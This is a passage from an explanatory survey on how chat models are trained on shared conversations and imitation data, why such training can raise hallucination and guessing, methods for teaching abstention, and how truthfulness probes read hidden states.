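Factual questions are also a fairly small part of what people ask. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations by their first message. Of these, 61.9% were requests for help with writing, and only 6.3% asked for factual information. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the largest topic was coding and software. Most of what a model learns from these conversations therefore has little to do with answering trivia questions, although a story or a program can also contain false statements.

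### Does it matter which conversations a developer uses?

Two models trained on different collections of shared conversations scored about the same on MT-bench, a common test in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 two-turn questions out of ten. Zheng and colleagues reported a score of 3.95 for the base model Llama 2 7B and 6.17 for Vicuna 7B, which was trained from it on ShareGPT conversations. They also trained the same base model on 45,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, all with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 6.03 with 33 million tokens of training data, less than a tenth of Vicuna's 370 million.

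Another version was trained on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes, and scored 5.86. The paper calls this markedly lower, which seems a bit strong for a difference of 0.17 when each of these datasets added about two points to the base model's score. The gap was larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 45.0% against 47.7%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on WildChat with Vicuna's settings and got 6.35 on MT-bench, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna in their test.

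These scores reflect how good the answers look to GPT-4, so two models with the same score could differ in how often they state falsehoods. The scores may also be slightly inflated. Zheng and colleagues warn that some visitors to their website may have typed in MMLU and MT-bench questions, which would have put them into the training data.

The collections differ in ways that are hard to see. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to tell which dataset a conversation came from. They hid the answers, deleted telltale markers such as the placeholders for people's names, and gave the users' messages to Qwen2.5-7B. A linear classifier on the model's hidden states distinguished WildChat from ShareGPT 86.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The users of the two also wanted different things. About 66% of the ShareGPT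 conversations involved technology, compared with 45% in WildChat. When Suh and Chang controlled for this by selecting subsets that matched in purpose, topic, kind of follow-up and length, the classifier was still right 83.2% of the time.

Truthfulness probes are also small classifiers on hidden states, so if a researcher takes the true statements from one dataset and the false ones from another, a probe can score well by detecting which dataset a statement came from.

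Some of the differences come from who takes part. People may be more likely to share a conversation on ShareGPT if ChatGPT did something impressive or funny. WildChat required no account, and Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) note in *Trust No Bot* that this may have encouraged people to use it for sensitive or forbidden requests. Automatic tools flagged more than 10% of WildChat's user messages as toxic, most of them sexual. A later release covers conversations up to July 2025, but in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes in traffic that did not look like ordinary conversation, and used only the conversations from before September 2024.

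### Consent

Among collections of real users' conversations, *WildChat* has the clearest consent procedure. Visitors had to accept an agreement on data collection, use and sharing, and then a second message, before they could type anything. Visitors to LMSYS's website accepted terms of use that allowed the release of their conversations, but this is weaker evidence that they knew about the release, because many people accept such terms without reading them.

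Consent is less clear for ShareGPT. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), which analysed ShareGPT conversations, argues that by using the extension, people consented to the collection and sharing of their conversations. That is a generous reading, because someone who publishes a conversation for a friend to read has made it public but has not obviously agreed to its use in training a chatbot. The same question arises for ShareChat, a newer collection that Suh and Chang also used. Its creators found public links to conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok in an internet archive, then downloaded the conversations.

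Consent also doesn't remove the private information that people type in. Zhao and colleagues used software to replace names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages, but it missed some. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), other researchers later reported more personal information to WildChat's creators, who took steps to remove it. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes an approach that gives users more control. They install a browser extension to contribute their conversations to an open dataset, and they can hold back any of them or ask for the removal of any they shared by accident.

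### Why missing and restricted data limit the science

The Vicuna team wrote in their announcement that they had no plan to release the dataset. LMSYS later wrote on its *FastChat* page, "We will not release the ShareGPT dataset," and instead provided dummy conversations for testing the training code.

Unofficial copies of the shared conversations exist, but it is unclear how they relate to Vicuna's training data. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* used one copy with about 52,000 conversations and another with 92,000. Zhao and colleagues counted 94,145 in theirs, and Suh and Chang started from a copy with 77,000 records. None of these has the 125,000 conversations used for later Vicuna versions. A researcher could train a similar model on one of these copies, but it would not be the model used in the published experiments.

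A ShareGPT user may have pasted a TruthfulQA question into ChatGPT, and Vicuna may have learned the answer from that conversation. With a model trained on WildChat, a researcher can search the training conversations for the question. They can also remove all the conversations about health, retrain the model, and see whether it repeats more medical myths or fewer. Nobody outside LMSYS can do either with Vicuna's original data.

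Licences add another obstacle. According to the announcement, use of the Vicuna demo is subject to LLaMA's licence, ShareGPT's privacy practices and OpenAI's terms for the data its models generate. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Business terms* (2023) contain a similar ban, with some exceptions. It isn't obvious how broadly these bans apply. The person who chatted with ChatGPT accepted OpenAI's terms, but a researcher who downloads that conversation from a third party may never have done so, and a small research model hardly competes with ChatGPT. Still, a university or company may prefer not to use such data while this is unclear.

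Stanford licensed the Alpaca data for non-commercial use only and restricted the models trained on it to research. The larger WildChat release has an ODC-By licence, which permits any use with attribution. But its answers also come from OpenAI's models, and the dataset creators' licence doesn't by itself determine what OpenAI allows. OpenAssistant avoids this problem by using volunteers' answers, but these are slow to collect.

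### What developers have added since Vicuna

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate one answer for each prompt. The training data contains no examples of answers to avoid, and the model did not generate the answers itself. The training stages that now usually follow address both limitations.

The older version of this process, summarised by Kilcher and colleagues, came from OpenAI. After supervised fine-tuning, people rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. They then use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers for this purpose, and LMSYS's website has collected many more comparisons by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking them to vote.

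Ai2's Olmo 3 is a well-documented example of a current recipe, with three stages after pretraining. The first stage is still supervised fine-tuning, and it still draws partly on shared conversations. The data for Olmo 3-Think includes users' questions from WildChat, but newer models wrote the answers, including written-out reasoning. Like Alpaca's data, this is synthetic, except that people supplied the questions. Zheng and colleagues had suggested doing much the same with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

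The second stage is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which does without a reward model. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, always measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (Δ₁ − Δ₂)),

where Δ₁ is the change in the log probability of the preferred answer since the frozen copy, Δ₂ is the same for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start nothing has changed, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer denies that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and the rejected one repeats the myth. If the log probability of the first has risen by 2 and that of the second has fallen by 3, then with β at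 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. Had somebody labelled the pair the other way round, the same procedure would teach the myth.

For many of its preference pairs, Ai2 used an answer from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and an answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one, without asking anyone to compare them. It assumed that the larger model's answer is usually better. That is probably right on average, but where both models have learned the same myth, neither answer corrects it.

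The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. If two of four attempts at a maths problem are correct, the average score is 0.5. The correct attempts score 1, so they become more likely, and the wrong ones score 0, so they become less likely. At this stage the model learns from its own answers, which Vicuna did not do. Software can compare a maths answer with a known solution and run tests on code, but it can't check an open-ended answer about knuckle-cracking in this way. For general conversation, Ai2 used another language model as the grader.

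## Does training on another chatbot's answers make a model more truthful?

Vicuna scored higher on TruthfulQA than its base model, LLaMA, after training on ChatGPT's answers. But it probably learned few new facts from them, and such training can also lead a model to answer questions it knows nothing about. Researchers use the term "imitation data" for training answers written by another chatbot, usually a stronger one. The chatbot that wrote the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

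### Vicuna's test scores

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on three different amounts of ShareGPT data and compared the results with LLaMA-7B itself.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.22 | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 0.32 | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 0.30 | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 0.32 | 47.1 | 6.00 |

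The TruthfulQA column gives the stricter multiple-choice score, so the rise from 0.22 to 0.32 means the true answer became the most probable one on about 80 more of the 817 questions. The smallest dataset, about 3,000 conversations, produced the whole gain, and training on 77 times as much data didn't raise the score further. GPT-4's grades on MT-bench follow the same pattern, but on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, the smallest dataset added 2 points and the full one added 12.

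So few conversations are unlikely to have corrected 80 separate misconceptions. More likely, LLaMA's pretraining text contained both the myths and their corrections, and fine-tuning changed which of the two the model tends to repeat. A base model continues the knuckle question as a typical web page might, while Vicuna continues it as ChatGPT would, often by saying there is no good evidence for the myth. If so, Vicuna learned a style that makes true answers more likely. Vicuna-7B still gave a false answer the highest probability on 68% of the questions. The style probably helps much less with obscure facts, because it can't supply a missing name or date.

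The rise on MMLU looks more like new knowledge, but fine-tuning may instead have helped the model apply what it already knew to exam questions, or users may have pasted similar questions into ChatGPT.

### What the raters missed

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested imitation more directly by training GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

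About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On Natural Questions, the test built from Google searches, the same kind of training lowered the scores.

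| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short trivia questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues also used ChatGPT to generate the trivia data, giving it examples from Natural Questions and asking for similar questions with answers of a few words. Training on this much smaller dataset closed more than a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and more than half for the 13B model.

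The raters' verdict makes sense because the models had picked up so much of ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 classified 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 99% after the model was trained on 20 million tokens. After 150 million tokens, the model used a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, both chatbots explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation was wrong throughout, which a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily miss.

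The Natural Questions scores probably overstate the loss of knowledge. The test counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so "Frank Sinatra" passes but a conversational sentence containing the name may fail. Training on ShareGPT conversations teaches a model to answer in such sentences, while the trivia data teaches it to give only the short answer. Gudibande and colleagues describe the test once as including three worked examples and once as including none, so it is unclear whether the model was shown the expected format. They also suspect that the conversational style conflicts with the benchmarks.

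They also found no improvement on MMLU, where Vicuna gained 12 points. It is unclear why the results differ. Vicuna had more training data and made three passes through it instead of one, and other training settings also differed. Either way, the pleasantness of an imitation model's answer is weak evidence that the answer is true.

### Why imitation might teach guessing

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021), written before ChatGPT existed, describes a problem with behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator does. If the demonstrator has more information than the model, the model learns to answer with more confidence than its own information justifies.

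John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, his example was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Suppose ChatGPT correctly answers "Solo" and a student model trains on that answer. If the student learned about the film in pretraining, training just gives it practice in stating a fact it has already learned. If it didn't, it gives "Solo" a low probability, so this token has a high loss and a large effect on the weights.

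The resulting update makes "Solo" a more likely answer to this question, which is useful but narrow. It may also make the student more likely to give a confident title whenever it has no information about the film, and this habit could carry over to every question it can't answer. "I don't know" would have been a better training answer for this student, but ChatGPT had the information and gave the title. Conversely, a student that can name the film may learn not to if its teacher can't.

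This is the knowledge-mismatch account of hallucination. It applies even when the teacher makes no mistakes, and it applies equally to answers people wrote. A stronger teacher should make the problem worse, because more of its answers will be beyond the student's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore want to avoid imitating better models.

### Testing the account with new facts

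Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed experiment on whether fine-tuning a model on new knowledge makes it hallucinate more, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a closed Google model, and simple questions drawn from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

The researchers first tested which answers the base model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different examples and collected the most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, making 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They grouped the remaining questions by how reliably the model answered them correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned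 models on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

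accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. With a half-and-half training set, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, it should score about 36.4%.

The model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were not in the training data, but by less.

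These results fit the mismatch account, but they don't isolate the habit of guessing. The models in the main experiment answered every question, so the falling scores show that they lost access to facts they had known. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose instead that this happens because new facts interfere with old ones about similar names.

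They first reproduced the effect on open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the unknown facts were left out of training.

The researchers then invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some places names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Training on a million places with city-like names reduced the model's accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while training on codes reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more similar to real ones. This suggests that the cause isn't a general habit of answering without knowledge, which should make both kinds of name do similar damage.

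Interference therefore looks like the better explanation for why models forget facts. This doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions whose answers the model had known, where answering regardless does no harm. The habit should show up as a failure to decline questions the model cannot answer.

### Does the model stop saying "I don't know"?

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on volunteer-written answers from the OpenAssistant collection. For each factual claim in an answer, they asked the base model five questions and checked whether its replies consistently supported the claim. The replies did so for about 79% of the claims.

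They then built three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 normal answers and 302 refusals, and only the claims in the normal answers differed. They tested the models by asking for biographies of 500 people.

| Share of factual claims in training that the model knew | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims in the other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
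| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The other two were also trained on answers containing facts that were new to them, which seems to have cancelled out most of the effect of the refusals. This is good evidence that training on new facts can teach a model to guess. However, the experiment used one starting model and one dataset, and the three training sets differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer.

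In their main comparison, Becker and colleagues rewrote the training answers to leave out what the model didn't know. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this cut unsupported claims in the biographies by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to 2,000 (calculated from their percentages), but also cut supported claims by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The TruthfulQA score hardly changed, at 55.5 against 54.4, so a model can become much less prone to inventing biographical details with little change in its TruthfulQA score.

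Having the base model write its own training answers doesn't seem to be enough to make it more truthful. Becker and colleagues tried this with an earlier method called FLAME, and the share of supported claims was slightly lower than with the volunteers' answers. A base model's answers already contain hallucinations, which training on them may reinforce.

### Training models to abstain

The most direct remedy is to change the training answer to "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the fact. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their half-and-half training set. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered about 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. The model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling also prevented most of the damage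 from long training.

Reinforcement learning can achieve a similar result without anyone labelling which facts the model knows. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty, and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which answered without access to documents. R-Tuning is the relabelling method.

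| Further training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning stopped the model from ever answering "I don't know", as the mismatch account predicts. So did reinforcement learning with two rewards, which gives −1 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If one attempt at a question is wrong and another admits uncertainty, both score −1, which is also their average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With three rewards, the wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model becomes more likely to admit uncertainty.

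A developer can set how cautious the model should be. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. Much ordinary training is equivalent to λ = 0, which gives the model no reason to abstain.

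Fixed rewards can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when most groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. The model learns to abstain, and once it abstains in every answer in a group, it can no longer learn from differences between them. Other models abstain too rarely, and training can be enough to change that. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before such training, but afterwards abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which often concern obscure facts.

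Reinforcement learning can also teach a model falsehoods, even though the model learns from its own answers rather than another chatbot's. It usually rewards a correct final answer without checking the reasoning before it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers in six open-weight models. They then tested how often the models chose these statements in multiple-choice questions. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average after the model had been rewarded for them, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training data. It rose just as much for statements that the model had retracted in its reasoning.

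### What this means for studies of imitation models

Newer chat models also learn from stronger ones, often by imitating their written-out reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained only in this way with versions that lacked the reasoning training. Average accuracy on two sets of factual questions fell in all five, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The largest drop was in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. A judge model graded the answers, so strict matching of the wording can't explain the drop.

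The knowledge mismatch may not explain all of it, either. Yao and colleagues found that such models often get stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) argues that the teacher models are overconfident and pass this overconfidence on. A student model can also imitate abilities it doesn't have. In *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), a model trained on another model's long reasoning tried to use search engines and made up the results.

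A false answer from Vicuna could therefore have several causes. LLaMA may never have learned the fact, or fine-tuning may have made the model less able to recall it. Vicuna may also have copied a mistake from ChatGPT, or learned from ChatGPT's correct answers to guess when it should have declined to answer. Researchers can put the same question to LLaMA many times, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their base model, and if LLaMA usually gets it right, fine-tuning is the likely cause. But researchers can't work out how many of the facts in Vicuna's training data were new to LLaMA, because LMSYS withheld the conversations.

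The loss of known facts may be fairly small in practice. Vicuna went through its data only three times, and Gekhman and colleagues found little harm until the model had learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which are also imitation data, its accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points lower after training. The effect on guessing could be larger, since Becker and colleagues' models rarely refused to write biographies.

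According to Yao and colleagues, the Qwen3 reasoning models below 32 billion parameters learned from larger models. OpenHalDet used two of these, Qwen3 8B and 14B. Gekhman and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers tried to match fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. This difference in training could explain some of the difference between the Llama and Qwen results in OpenHalDet, although the two families differ in many other ways.

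## How is truthfulness read from a model's hidden states?

Researchers usually read truthfulness from hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. Truthfulness probes' scores have ranged from chance to nearly perfect, partly because studies differ in who wrote the false statements.

### Building a probe

Researchers first collect statements or answers and label each one true or false. This is easy for statements generated from a table of facts, but harder for answers that a model wrote freely. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about short passages. Software checked whether each answer contained or closely resembled a reference answer, and a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged whether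 the passage supported LLaMA's answer. The researchers trained their probes on Mistral's labels. Because a probe learns to predict the labels it is given, it can also learn Mistral's mistakes.

Next, the researcher runs the model on each text, without changing the model's weights, and records hidden states. Salehmohamed and colleagues saved hidden states from 32 layers for up to 96 tokens per answer, with 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. That takes about 25 megabytes per answer, or more than 350 gigabytes for some 15,000 answers. Most probes need only one token at one layer, which takes up 8 kilobytes.

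Researchers usually read the hidden state at the last token of the statement or answer, although they can also read it at the last token of the question, as in HALP. The best layer varies, but Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that it typically lay between the middle and the end of the network. Researchers often try every layer, but if they choose the best of 32 layers by its score on the test items, that score will be partly luck. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses the SAPLMA probe from 2023, avoids this by choosing the layer on separate development data.

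Finally, the researcher fits the classifier to most of the examples and tests it on the rest.

### Two ways to find a direction

The most common probe is logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it computes the probability that the statement is true as

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w · h is the sum of the products of their entries, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels a high probability. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 parameters.

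The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far a hidden state lies along it. If true and false statements separate along a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

A simpler method needs no training. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and four statements had these values.

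| Statement | Label | Hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | true | (4, 1) |
| Three is larger than two. | true | (6, 3) |
| Paris is in Spain. | false | (1, 0) |
| Two is larger than three. | false | (3, 2) |

The hidden states of the true statements average (5, 2) and those of the false ones average (2, 1), so the difference θ is (3, 1). To classify a new statement with the hidden state (5, 1), we subtract the midpoint of the two averages, (3.5, 1.5), which leaves (1.5, −0.5). The dot product of this with θ is 3 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 4, and σ(4) is 0.98, so the statement is probably true.

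Logistic regression finds a different direction in this example. With enough training and no penalty on large weights, w approaches a multiple of (1, −1). Both true statements score 3 along this direction, and both false ones score 1. The topic adds (2, 2) to the statements about numbers, which doesn't change their scores, so the direction is an excellent classifier. But it doesn't match how truth changes the hidden states here, because moving along it lowers the second number, and true statements have a higher second number than false ones on the same topic.

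In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe this weakness of logistic regression and recommend using the difference of means to find a truth direction. To classify data similar to the training data, they first multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which corrects for features such as the topic. The choice between the two methods matters most when researchers want to alter hidden states as well as read them.

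### Testing a probe on a new topic

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, one of the best detectors in OpenHalDet. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling sentence patterns from tables of facts. For example, one true statement gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1, and a false version gives it as 34, a number taken from another row of the table.

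Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which cities belong to which countries. With hidden states from LLaMA2-7b's best layer, its accuracy averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta, the average was 71%. When they gave OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, it was right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, although a model this weak may handle such prompts badly.

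The probability of a sentence is a poor substitute for a probe, because every extra word lowers it. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence about water. The probe scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

### A direction without labels

A probe trained on labels requires questions that people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs only the questions. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

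For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the hidden state of each. The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and does the same for the "No" states. It then looks for a logistic probe that gives each pair sensible probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss for one pair is

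[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The consistency term on the left is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term on the right is smallest when one of them is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

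Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by outputting 0.5 for every input. The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss doesn't show which end of the CCS direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test set, so no reported accuracy could fall below 50%.

CCS was tested on six models that predate ChatGPT, using ten datasets. These included film reviews, where "true" meant that a label such as "positive" was correct. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the datasets.

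In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This suggests that the hidden states still carried the right answers when the model's output got worse. However, the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

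Properties other than truth can also satisfy the CCS loss. If every prompt mentions somebody's opinion, for example, agreement with that opinion flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions just as truth does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction, which may not be the case. This could be one reason CCS did badly in OpenHalDet.

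### Do different kinds of truth share a direction?

If a model represents truth in general, a direction found with statements about cities should also separate true and false statements about numbers. Marks and Tegmark tested this on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so that the models would almost certainly know whether they were true.

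To decide which hidden states to read, Marks and Tegmark prompted a model to judge a false statement about Chicago as true or false. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a prompt containing a true statement about Toronto. The model's verdict changed when they replaced hidden states at certain positions, including the statement's final word and full stop. They therefore read the hidden state at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13B model.

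They then plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which these varied most, without using the labels. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements on the same topic formed separate clusters. But in the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association instead of truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so this feature correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Beijing is not in China". Training a probe on both kinds should cancel the feature out, and it improved the probe's accuracy on other datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements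 about the meanings of Spanish words.

The truth probes might still have been detecting how likely the text was. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets, especially where true statements are improbable, as many negated ones are. This is good evidence that the truth probes detected more than how likely the text was.

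None of this separates truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because the statements they tested are uncontroversial. This is a serious gap for hallucination research, since a direction that tracked common belief would classify statements about cities and numbers correctly but would also classify the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis as true.

### Whose falsehoods?

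Probes can learn from statements that other people wrote, from answers that come with a dataset, or from the model's own answers.

| Training material | Example of a falsehood | What a high score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements by others | Hydrogen's atomic number given as 34 | The model's hidden states differ when it reads true and false statements |
| Dataset answers | A wrong option from TruthfulQA, placed after its question | The hidden states differ when it reads right and wrong answers |
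| The model's own answers | A dissertation title that the model invented | The hidden states differ when it answers correctly and when it hallucinates |

A model's hallucinations occur only in answers it generates itself. It may easily classify the statement that hydrogen's atomic number is 34 as false, but it would be unlikely to generate that statement. The false answers it does generate are ones it assigned a high probability, often because it had never learned the right answer. In those cases, the hidden states may contain nothing that would reveal the error.

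Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked, and tested a probe on them that had been trained on supplied statements from all six of their topics. The probe was only 60% accurate at layer 20, the best layer for the supplied statements, and 64% accurate at the best layer for the generated sentences. It called about 70% of the generated sentences true, although fewer than half were. Using some of these sentences to adjust the cut-off raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probe may rate any plausible sentence as true, and a model's own sentences are usually plausible.

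*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared real and artificial errors. LLaMA-2-13B wrote news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions from source material in the prompt, and annotators marked anything the source didn't support. For the artificial errors, the researchers used summaries that people had edited to make them wrong, or changed the source so that a good answer no longer matched it.

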